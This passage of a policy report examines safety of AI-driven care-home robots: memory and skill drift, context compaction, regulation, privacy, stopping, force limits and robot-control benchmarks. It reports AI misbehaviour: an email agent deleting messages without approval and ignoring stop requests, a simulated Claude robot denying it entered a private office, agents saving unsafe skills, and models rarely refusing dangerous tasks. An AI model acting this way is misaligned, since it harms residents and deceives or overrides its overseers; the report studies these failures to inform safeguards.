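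Saved skills did worst in that study, failing 56% of the tests that covered them, out of 720 tests in all. One assistant wrote itself a tool that hid private details only when asked to. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) carried only the saved skills into a fresh session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm during harmless tasks. In this study, however, the researchers had deliberately given the agents malicious jobs first. When they used harmless jobs instead, the average rate of harm in the fresh session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. A care robot would therefore probably need bad teaching to pick up harmful skills, but an impatient night worker showing it how to bypass a mixing valve would be enough.

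None of these experiments used a physical robot, so their rates shouldn't be applied to one. But they show that a system can pass its tests and then become less safe through use, even if its model stays the same.

### The inbox that was too big

An agent can also lose an instruction within a single job. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest what to delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting emails anyway. She sent three messages telling it to stop, then ran to her computer to stop it.

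Yue's explanation was compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary because a model can read only so much at once. She said that the arrangement had worked well on a small practice inbox, but the real one was big enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes this account to Yue, so the evidence for the cause is mainly her own diagnosis.

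An experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Lost in Context Compaction*, makes that diagnosis credible. They set up a similar inbox and ran it 100 times. The agent deleted nothing without approval before compaction, but did so in 30 runs afterwards. The summary dropped the instruction in 75 runs, and the agent deleted without approval in 28 of those (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 runs (8%) where the summary kept the instruction.

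Yue's instruction was therefore probably lost in compaction, as she said. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after being told to stop, since those messages were new. That was a separate failure in the means of interrupting the agent.

In real coding sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A robot could similarly remember that it is running a bath but forget that it must not use the kettle. This is a practical concern because Astribot built Philia on OpenClaw.

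The obvious remedy is to keep standing instructions out of the summary. Wang and colleagues tried a program that stores them separately and adds them back after each compaction, and more than 90% of the instructions survived. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) goes further and proposes giving each restriction its own record of what it protects and what evidence would justify lifting it. Without that evidence, a restriction such as the kettle ban would stay in place however many times the memory was compacted.

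### Approving changes in advance

Product regulators have dealt with changing products before. In 2022, the United States Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In its guidance for devices with AI, the FDA asks the maker to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test each one, and assess the risks. The maker can then release those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

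A bathing robot may not count as a medical device, but the idea applies well to some of what it learns. The plan could let the robot adjust a resident's usual water temperature between 34 and 40 degrees, and the maker could test both ends of the range. The idea would also suit a new version of the action model, which the maker trains and tests once and then sends to every robot.

It works much less well for free-form notes. Twenty robots that revise their notes every night produce 7,300 new versions a year. Software could test them all, but somebody would still have to decide what to test, and nobody reading a remark about milk would know to check the bath thermometer. It works even less well for new skills, because a maker can't describe a skill in its plan without knowing that the robot will invent it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites robots that taught themselves to handle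 objects in ways their training had not covered.

The maker could restrict the robot to filling in a form with boxes for temperature, mobility and allergies. That would make the plan workable, but the robot could no longer record notes such as "has been frightened of the hoist since she slipped". Those may be the most useful notes it has, because it helps frail people undress.

### Reviewing conduct

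Employers set limits for a new care assistant, watch how the person works and hold reviews, rather than trying to list everything the assistant might learn. The August review recommends a similar approach for AI, in which learning something never automatically brings permission to use it. The robot could practise a new way of lifting in simulation, but would need someone's approval before trying it on a resident, and it could never widen its own authority.

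The review could follow the design of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiment. The home or an outside inspector would copy the robot's memory, give the copy a fixed set of requests in simulation, and repeat them with the memory empty. If the robot stirs the bath before measuring in only one case, the reviewer knows that a note is responsible and can look for it.

The reviewer has to test enough requests to find a rare problem. Suppose that memory causes the robot to make a mistake on one request in a hundred. The chance that none of 40 independent test requests reveals the problem is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. With 300 requests, it falls to about 5%. Reviews also have to be frequent enough. A robot that handles 50 requests a day would handle about 1,500 between monthly reviews, and a resident could be scalded on the second day.

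Reading the model's reasoning helps with some kinds of memory more than others. Das and colleagues built a monitor that caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the assistant had rewritten its rules or memory procedures, but only 55% when it had rewritten its tools and skills. The reasoning can look harmless even when the saved code is faulty, so a reviewer needs to read the code as well.

Periodic review is still the better answer for notes and skills, since it doesn't depend on anyone predicting them. But it finds problems late, which is a reason to keep the valve that stops the tap from delivering water above 40 degrees, because no note can override it.

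### Evidence and privacy

After the June bath, an investigator would need the note "Prefers things done quickly", its older versions, and the remark about tea. If the harness overwrites its notes every night, she will find only the last version and may conclude that the resident asked for a quick bath.

Summaries are also poor evidence because they can omit why something changed. Wang and Srivastava (2026), in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, simulated households in which someone fell ill, recovered and fell ill again. The robot had to find objects such as a drinking glass, which tended to move to the bedroom during the illness. By a week after the recovery, robots that wrote summaries had 426 notes placing objects in rooms they had moved to, and none mentioned that anyone had been ill. When the researchers told one version why the objects had moved,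 it dropped the reason from its notes in seven of eight runs. Robots with a plain list of where they had seen each object found it in the first room they searched 82% of the time, compared with 76% or 77% for robots with summaries alone.

The full history took up less than 75 kilobytes a day, or about 27 megabytes a year, so storage costs are no reason to delete it. Privacy is a much better reason, because those histories also named the people in each room. In a care home, they would show who was in whose bedroom and who had stopped getting up. *MEMORA* (2026), which builds robot memory from first-person video, warns that someone could use such records for surveillance.

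New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from a US think tank, explains why existing privacy law is hard to apply to agent memory. People can't meaningfully consent to uses they never see, and they often can't review or withdraw what an agent has kept. European law also requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and to collect no more than they need, but agents are useful partly because they combine whatever data they have.

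A rule that limited the tea remark to serving tea would have helped both privacy and safety, because it would have prevented the quick thermometer check. But the two conflict over deletion. If the resident asks the home in July to erase everything the robot knows about her, the home may lose the proof of what happened in June. European law lets an organisation refuse erasure where it needs the data for a legal claim, but nobody may know yet that there will be one.

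A reasonable compromise would separate the memory that the robot uses from an archive that it can't read. The home would delete her notes from the robot's memory as soon as she asked. The archive would hold old notes, their sources and the tool calls for a fixed period, and open only after an accident or at her request. Three years would make sense in England, where people usually have that long to bring an injury claim. The home should delete video from bedrooms and bathrooms within days unless something has gone wrong. Each note should also link to whatever the robot derived from it, because deleting the tea remark achieves little if "Prefers things done quickly" remains.

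### Copied, replaced and wiped

So far "the robot" has meant one machine with one memory and one model. These can be separated, and then it is unclear what the home's permission covers. The philosopher John Locke tied personal identity and responsibility for past acts to continuity of consciousness, which later readers often took to mean memory, but a rule like that is hard to apply to robots.

Suppose first that the home buys a second robot and copies the first one's memory into it. Both robots now have notes about running the same baths, though only the first ran them. Astribot designed Philia to work roughly this way, with a single assistant and a shared memory directing several robots. The second robot shouldn't inherit the first one's permission along with its notes. It may have a badly calibrated thermometer, or work on a different floor, where it has no legitimate reason to know about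 the residents on the first robot's floor. The record of conduct should carry over only in part. If a note led the first robot to scald someone, the home should stop both robots, because the second has the same note. A year without accidents is weaker evidence that the second robot is safe, because it depended partly on the first robot's hands.

If the maker replaces the robot's model but keeps its memory, the robot is more like a new assistant who has read the old one's handover notes. Residents would probably still regard it as the same robot, since it knows their names and how they like their tea. But the eight models in Dabas and colleagues' experiment responded very differently to the same kinds of memory, so good conduct under the old model is weak evidence about the new one. The home should suspend permission for risky jobs until the robot has been through the review again. It should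 also keep the old record on file, labelled with the model that was in use at the time.

Finally, suppose that the home wipes the robot's memory. The product inspector would welcome this, because the robot is again close to the machine that passed the test. But the manager let the robot run that resident's bath alone because its memory held the note about numb feet. She should withdraw that permission until staff have restored the essential facts. The record of the robot's conduct should be kept in a file that the robot can't edit and the home can't clear by resetting the machine. Otherwise a home could wipe the robot after a bad accident and present it to the next inspector as new.

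## What a physical body changes

If a robot scalds a resident, the care home can't undo the injury the way it can restore the robot's notes from a backup. Software agents can also cause permanent losses, such as by deleting the only copy of a file, but a careful company can keep copies of nearly everything. With hot water, the harm depends on how quickly someone steps in. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission warns that water at 60°C can cause serious burns in about six seconds, compared with about five minutes at 49°C. A nurse down the corridor might arrive in time to prevent serious burns at 49°C, but not at 60°C.

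A nurse has time to step in while a robot fills a bath, but physical contact happens much faster. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and in that time a robot arm moving at one metre per second travels 25 centimetres. Approving the plan beforehand doesn't solve this, because the robot can grip someone wrongly while carrying out a sensible plan such as "help her out of the bath". European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but Perlo and colleagues find it unclear how anyone could use that right during a physical encounter with a robot.

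A robot can knock over or film people who never asked to share a corridor with it. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reports that Google tells developers to keep identifiable people away from a robot that uses its models until they have been notified and have consented. Developers can manage this in a laboratory, but a care home has visitors, paramedics and residents whose dementia may prevent them from consenting, and a single refusal could close a corridor to the robot. A similar problem arises under European drone rules with people "uninvolved" in a flight, but a drone pilot can usually choose another route.

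The robot also carries its sensors into bedrooms and bathrooms. If the home switches off the cameras while a resident undresses, the robot may not notice that she has slipped. A depth sensor that measures distances without recording faces would be a reasonable compromise. The home also needs its own record of where the robot has been. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, put five Claude models in charge of a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed their scenarios to bring out failures, so this isn't a normal rate of lying, but a location log would show where the robot had been whether or not it told the truth.

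### Stopping without falling over

A welding arm is easy to stop because it is bolted to the floor. Machinery standards allow engineers to cut its power at once, brake it and then cut the power, or brake it and leave the power on. Cutting the power at once is the simplest option and the least likely to fail, but it can be the most dangerous one for a humanoid robot, which stays upright only while its motors keep making small corrections. Without power, the robot falls and may land on the person who pressed the stop button.

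A safe stop therefore has to bring the robot into a position where it can stay without hurting anyone, and it must hurt nobody on the way there. Ending the robot's movement is not enough. Perlo and colleagues note that British aviation rules already require something similar of drones, which must be able to return safely to the ground if their systems fail or they lose their connection.

*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility Robotics' latest humanoid dropping to its knees when a person comes round the corner. This is a good response in a warehouse, because a kneeling robot has less far to fall. But if a resident were leaning on the robot's arm in a care home bathroom, she would go down with it. Opening the hand would drop her, and freezing with the hand closed might trap her wrist. The robot should probably stay standing, hold still,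 call a nurse, and loosen its grip once the resident has hold of a rail.

Engineers traditionally keep stop circuits simple so that they work when everything else has broken. A humanoid can't have one that simple, because stopping safely takes power, working balance software and some idea of where the resident is. The nearest equivalent is a separate balance controller with its own reserve of battery power, which keeps working if the general-purpose model crashes or the wifi drops. The home would also want any stop ordered by a person to last until a person lifts it, even if the robot may restart by itself after pausing for a passer-by.

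### Force, speed and distance

Engineers distinguish physical safety from semantic safety. Physical safety concerns how hard, how fast and how close to people a robot moves, regardless of why it moves. Semantic safety depends on understanding the situation, such as knowing that a request for something "toasty" doesn't mean it should be scalding.

The best-known numerical limits for physical safety come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It sets limits for each part of the body. A robot that traps someone against a wall may press on the chest with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase, on the thigh with up to 220 newtons, and on the face with up to 65. For a brief blow, after which the person can move away, the limits double for the chest and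 thigh but not for the face.

Engineers can turn a force limit into a speed limit. The specification treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness (k) of 25,000 newtons per metre. All the energy of the collision goes into squeezing that spring, which gives a maximum speed of

v = F / √(μk)

where F is the force limit and μ combines the two masses that collide: μ = 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂). The chest counts as 40 kilograms. If the moving part of a robot arm has an effective mass of 20 kilograms, μ is 13.3 kilograms, and with F at 280 newtons the arm may move at up to 0.49 metres per second. Apply the same formula to a whole 70-kilogram humanoid walking into someone, and the limit drops to 0.35 metres per second, about a quarter of normal walking pace.

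The alternative to limiting contact is to prevent it, by making the robot stop before anyone can reach it. The necessary distance is how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot is still, plus a margin for sensor error. Standards usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose that the robot moves at one metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to notice someone and then takes 0.4 seconds to brake:

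- the person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres
- the robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres before braking, and about 0.2 metres while it slows down

That makes the distance 1.1 metres before any margin. A robot that kept this distance in a care-home corridor would spend much of the day standing still. When a robot helps someone into a bath, the distance is zero, so only the contact limits can protect that person.

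Those limits suit factory workers better than residents. The specification's pressure limits are based on tests of when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. A woman of 88 with brittle bones could be injured well below them, and if she has lost feeling she won't pull away. ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, including those used in personal care, only partly fills this gap. Its first edition, from 2014, had no comparable table of forces and left makers to set limits through their own risk assessments. According to Perlo and colleagues, the 2025 edition emphasises reliable sensors, handling uncertainty, and checking decisions with more than one kind of sensor.

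Falling is a bigger gap. A 35-kilogram humanoid, about the weight of Unitree's G1, releases roughly 200 joules if its centre of mass drops 60 centimetres. The 280-newton limit for a blow to the chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules, so the robot would exceed it if even 1% of the energy of its fall went into someone's chest. Limiting arm speed doesn't prevent this. ISO experts have been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile robots that have to balance actively, but it is for industrial settings, not care homes. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside cages within 18 months and says the standards for this are nowhere near ready. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety,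 while fewer dealt with standards.

Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues that physical safety layers shouldn't depend on the AI being right, and that a chatbot's logic shouldn't decide whether a heavy arm can swing near someone's face. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* similarly advises developers to leave collisions and force to separate controllers built for the particular hardware. An earlier model stops when people come near, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

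### Knowing what "toasty" means

A robot could pour a kettle of boiling water into an occupied bath while staying within every limit on force, speed and distance. Detecting the danger requires an understanding of what boiling water does to people.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests measure this kind of understanding. The 2025 version, ASIMOV-2.0, tested whether models could recognise risks of injury in text and pictures, detect danger developing in video, and stay within limits specific to one robot's body, such as a maximum load. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, every leading model tested broke such constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the body, the physics and the picture together. Those models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now well out of date.

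ASIMOV-Agentic, which came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, tests a model that directs an action model through tool calls. Hansen and Xu list four abilities, and the bath supplies an example of each:

- **Enforcing safety constraints:** The model should refuse a call that would add boiling water to the bath.
- **Monitoring the surroundings:** It should notice that the resident has climbed in while the hot tap is still running.
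- **Judging feasibility:** It should work out that it can't lift her with one hand on the rail.
- **Seeking clarification:** It should ask what she means by "toasty" if it has no note of her usual temperature.

Google put the detailed results in a separate safety report, and its launch announcement gives no ASIMOV-Agentic scores. The announcement does give results for two other tests, which Utomo sets out. One measures how well a model follows safety instructions, and the other how well it detects people within a metre.

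| Model | Safety instructions | People within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6, which Google released in April 2026 specifically for robots, did much worse than two general-purpose models. ER 2 improved greatly in under four months. It still gets the distance test wrong about one time in fourteen, which would be alarming in a device that was a resident's only protection from a moving arm.

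Asking and refusing also have drawbacks. A robot that queries every request will annoy residents until someone tells it to stop, and one that refuses to help a woman to the toilet may leave her to try alone. A workable rule is to go ahead when a mistake would do little harm, ask when one reading of the request is safe and another isn't, and refuse when no reading is safe. Under this rule, the robot should ask what a resident means by "nice and toasty" the first time. It should refuse to add boiling water to an occupied bath, however the resident phrases the request.

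Current models too rarely refuse dangerous tasks when they control robots. In RoboHarm, a benchmark from September 2026, three AI systems controlled real two-armed robots and were given five dangerous tasks. They explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task, leaving only two in the other 280 trials (Popular AI (2026), *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*). Some of the attempts may still have failed through clumsiness, but that is not a reliable safeguard.

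*Inspect Robots* (2026) gave four of the tasks to six models. Four of the six refused in most trials when the instruction amounted to stabbing a baby doll. No model refused more than 5% of the time when asked to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster, or a lithium power bank in a pot of water. This pattern suggests that the models recognise a request that looks violent far more readily than one that is dangerous because of heat or electricity, although they may have assumed that the toaster was unplugged. An overheated bath is a danger of the second kind.

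Asking a model questions in text can miss these weaknesses. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested Claude models on six everyday scenarios, both in writing and by having them run a simulated robot. In writing, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When running the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. So a model may know that toddlers shouldn't have knives and still fail to apply that knowledge to what its cameras show.

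Robots also inherit their models' vulnerability to manipulation. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* quotes the researcher Alexander Robey as saying that robots need protection well beyond current alignment work. A good score for the model also doesn't certify the whole robot. As *ARC* points out, ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't address what a particular robot may do at a particular site, and no general test could include a rule specific to one home, such as one about kettles.

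### How reliable is reliable enough?

A 99% reliable robot that makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Rachman and colleagues warn that these mistakes could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. To work out how reliable a robot in a care home would need to be, we would also have to know how many of the mistakes injure someone and how many injuries the home would accept.

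Most mistakes are minor, such as dropping a towel. If one in 1,000 injures somebody, a robot that is 99% reliable and makes 36,500 mistakes a year causes about 36 injuries a year. Twenty such robots cause 730, or two a day, and the home would close within the week. To get down to one injury a year across all twenty, mistakes would have to be 730 times rarer, or one in 73,000 movements, which is a reliability of 99.9986%. If one mistake in 100 causes an injury, the home needs 99.99986% to meet the same target.

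However, an average can hide how reliable the robots are at the movements that matter most. Suppose that 200 of each robot's daily movements involve hot water or a resident's weight. Twenty robots make 1.46 million such movements a year, so a home that would accept one serious mistake a year needs 99.99993% reliability for them. For each robot's other 9,800 daily movements, 99.9% might be enough, because the staff could tolerate each robot dropping or misplacing something about ten times a day.

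To be 95% confident that serious mistakes are rarer than one in 1.46 million movements, testers need about three times that many movements, 4.4 million, without a serious mistake. One robot making 200 movements a day would take 60 years. A thousand robots could do it in 22 days, provided that nobody updated the model during the test and the robots' notes didn't change how they behaved.

Robots are still far from ready for safety-critical work. Google reports that Gemini Robotics 2 succeeds in picking things up from a table 68.4% of the time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the company's reasoning model in safety-critical settings such as healthcare.

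The model doesn't have to reach 99.99993% alone, though. Google DeepMind compares the semantic, physical and operational layers of its safety framework to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but together they stop most accidents. If the model requests scalding water once in 1,000 baths and the valve fails to block one in 1,000 of those requests, the resident gets scalding water once in a million baths, provided the two fail for unrelated reasons. A mechanical valve's failures are nearly unrelated to the model's, but a second copy of the model would share many of the first one's errors.

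### Does a body add anything new?

A sceptic could say that none of this requires a robot. Software agents already cause physical harm through the people and machines they direct. An agent that controls a building's boiler can scald every resident at once, and a chatbot can give a tired carer the wrong temperature.

Google's tests give this objection some support, because the same reasoning model can direct either a robot or a person. Utomo reports that ER 2 scored 74.0% with a person controlling the robot remotely, 60.0% with an action model controlling a real robot, and 42.9% with an action model controlling a simulated robot. If the planner is the same in all three cases, it is odd to govern it strictly in one and ignore it in the others.

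But the person scored higher, probably because people fill in what an instruction leaves out and recover from a bad grasp. People can also refuse, so replacing a carer with a robot removes a safety check that nobody had to design. If a tablet told a carer to empty a kettle into an occupied bath, she would almost certainly put the kettle down, whereas the robots in RoboHarm mostly carried on.

The boiler is a better case for the sceptic because the software controls the water with no human in between. Perlo and colleagues accept that many risks of embodied AI extend those of software, but argue that others arise only when software interacts with the physical world. The objection can be checked against each of the four categories in their taxonomy. The last two columns of the table combine their examples with those from the care home.

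| Category | Risks | What software can do without a robot | What a robot's body adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate and accidental harm | Give dangerous advice, overheat a boiler | Blows, crushing and falls |
| Informational | Privacy violations, misinformation | Read messages, listen through fixed microphones | Cameras in bedrooms, and mistakes about nearby objects that lead to unsafe movements |
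| Economic | Job losses, inequality, concentrated power | Replace desk work | Replace physical work too |
| Social | Bias, unclear liability, lack of trust, unhealthy attachment, upheaval in society | Cause all of these | Make attachment stronger, and let a biased decision injure someone on the spot |

The sceptic is largely right about the social row and the economic row, except on which jobs are lost. In the physical row, the boiler example shows that software agents can also cause irreversible harm and affect unwilling bystanders. An agent that runs a home's hot water should therefore have a written scope of authority, a log and a supervisor, just as a robot should.

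The objection does not hold for contact, falls or access. Unlike a humanoid, a boiler stays in the basement, so its maker knows where it will be and it is not going to fall on a resident. The objection does not hold for testing either, because the Claude models that behaved well in writing did much worse with a simulated body. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue on related grounds that physical AI needs its own alignment techniques and evaluations. Part of the gap between the written and simulated results comes from poor perception and may shrink as models get better at seeing. A humanoid will still be heavy, however, and the home will still need to know what happens when somebody presses stop.

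## Evidence that one model can do all of this

The care-home robot works out what a request means, picks its own tools, keeps notes and moves a body. Engineers could build it from several separate programs, each with its own maker and its own tests. Capability convergence is the coming together of these abilities in one system. People who expect it tend to run three claims together, and the evidence for each is different:

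- General training gives a model robot skills, even if nobody trains it on robots.
- One model can replace the separate planner and controller.
- Memory, tools and a body already work together in one system.

### Robot skill from general training

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) provides some of the earliest evidence. In August 2025, eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, spent a day in a warehouse trying to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. The organisers split them at random into a team with access to Claude and a team without it. Claude's team finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, Claude's team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some bad advice online, gave up on the easiest way to connect and eventually needed a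 hint.

Neither team got a robot to fetch a ball by itself, though Claude's team came closer. At one point its robot nearly ran over the other team. Claude's team had told it to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, and the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off.

The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. It also measured how much Claude helped people rather than what it could do alone. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, couldn't do the tasks without people and got stuck connecting to the robot.

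By June 2026 that had changed. In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it three times. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help.

| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
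| All five tasks in the comparison | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

These are mostly programming tasks, such as reading the robot's camera and writing software to detect the ball. The robot could already walk. When Claude tried to fetch the ball, it moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it all the way back. A person steering the robot by hand sees the ball drift off course and corrects the next push. Claude's program couldn't do that well enough, although a researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that fetched the ball. In a care home, a model like this might connect itself to a new hoist within minutes but still be unable to lift anyone safely.

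Ilie and colleagues say that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. They credit general scaling, which means training larger models with more data and computing power.

Anthropic and Andon Labs saw a similar pattern with a small drone. In Project Pilot, a model had to use a photograph to find a particular person in an office and then follow them. Andon Labs, which builds tests for AI agents, turned this job into a simulated benchmark called Drone-Bench. Its five sub-tasks are building a 3D map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, detecting the person and keeping them in view. The pass mark for each was the performance of a program that Andon's staff had written with help from coding agents.

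Andon ran 15 models from three developers. The best, Claude Fable 5, passed four of the sub-tasks but reached only about 47% of the pass mark on building the map. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than Andon's own program did. But errors in its map led to errors in locating the drone and planning its route. It couldn't fly the drone from room to room, and once flew it into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

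The score of four out of five is also a best case, because it counts a sub-task as passed if the model passed it in at least one of ten simulations. On average, Fable 5 passed three. Across the models tested, typical performance was about six months behind the best performance. A care home should judge a model by its typical run, or by its worst run where hot water is involved.

Until late summer 2026, general-purpose models could program robots well but were poor at moving them directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of twelve models with several kinds of body. When the models directed an arm's gripper themselves, the best completed 5.5% of attempts at 40 simulated kitchen tasks. No model got a simulated humanoid up off the floor.

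*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, on RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra had 50 attempts at each task, with no extra training and no specialist model between it and the arms. It succeeded 22.48% of the time, ahead of all 40 specialist robot models on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, scored 19.34%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% with the same set-up. The comparison is slightly unfair to the specialists, because the language models also received a written description of each task and how it was scored.

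Astra's average hides enormous differences between tasks:

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Sort objects by a verbal description | 30% | 0.7% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |

Astra often interpreted the task correctly but carried it out badly. In one attempt at the tower, it knocked over what it had built while reaching for the next block. Zhang and colleagues also tested Astra on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. The row for pouring is relevant to any plan to have Astra handle a kettle.

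General training alone may not explain the newest results. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines many benchmarks into one rating. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that, across 21 language models, those that are better at coding usually rate higher with robots too (a rank correlation of 0.81), as you would expect if robot skill were a by-product of general ability. But GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, rates 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2 rates 190 points higher. On Playground's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark, so these gaps mean about nine times the odds for Astra (10^(382/400) ≈ 9) and three times for Fable.

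Playground believes that the leading labs have started to tune their models for robots, though it says it can't determine the cause from its public results. The suspicion is reasonable in OpenAI's case, since Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt a humanoid robot laboratory in San Francisco in early 2025 and has collected large amounts of data there.

The older evidence is therefore the best support for the claim. Claude learned to program a robot dog and parts of a drone's job, though Anthropic had not set out to teach it robotics. That should interest regulators more than the record scores, because it means a company can release a model for office work that turns out to be able to operate machinery.

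### Planner and controller in one

In the usual design, a reasoning model plans the bath and an action model moves the robot's fingers. Astra's results raised the possibility of dropping the action model.

One model already looks able to do all of this for slow work with arms. According to Huxiu's October article, Nvidia researchers tested Astra on the RoboLab-120 benchmark. It succeeded 66.3% of the time when it directly produced the robot's movements, and 74.8% when it also had agent software that kept track of the job and gave it tools. Both rates were higher than those of the specialist models on the same benchmark. With the agent software, vague instructions worked about as well as standard ones, which is encouraging for residents who might, for example, ask for a "toasty" bath.

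*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports similar evidence from a test on a real two-armed robot. Astra picked out the right object in 90% of attempts when it controlled the arms from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only choose from ready-made movements, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier version of the task. This suggests that restricting a capable model to fixed skills can limit its performance, though the test was small and covered one kind of task, and Toropov's company, Toloka, sells training data to AI developers.

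Legs are much harder to control, mainly because of delay. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes about 83 commands a second. Models that answered without prior reasoning produced one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers had to pause the simulation while each model responded, or the robot would have fallen over before the first command arrived. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that when someone let Astra drive a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for five seconds.

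Even systems that people describe as running on one model leave some of the work to other software. An arm bolted to a bench can wait five seconds for its next instruction, but a humanoid needs something faster to keep it upright. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a real humanoid on which Astra directed the hands while a high-frequency controller handled the legs. The same researchers found that Astra did worse when it had to set the angle of every joint than when it specified where the gripper should go and left the joints to other software.

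Fine handling is another weakness. Huxiu's September article reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest between four general-purpose models, in which Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.28% and Astra second with 75.99%. The general-purpose models scored far better than specialist models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four scored below the specialist Paimon on general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. In one episode, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When told to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it steadily with both hands.

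Specialist models have also improved. Parada describes Google's Gemini Robotics 2 tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand that can move in 22 independent ways. The model can also pack objects tightly using simpler two-fingered grippers. Google's reasoning model can get different types of robot to work together on a job that one robot couldn't do alone. Parada admits that the robots still need to move faster.

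Google makes a leading general-purpose model and still keeps reasoning and movement in separate models. You could read that as evidence against merging them. The evidence was weak in July, before anyone had seen Astra, but Google then released another dedicated action model in November.

#### Two models that disagree

If neither kind of model is good at everything, the obvious answer is to use both and let the general-purpose model supervise. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that pairing Astra with π0.5, an action model from the company Physical Intelligence, worked substantially better than standalone control. π0.5 proposed movements, and Astra reviewed and corrected them. The drawback was the cost of consulting Astra so often.

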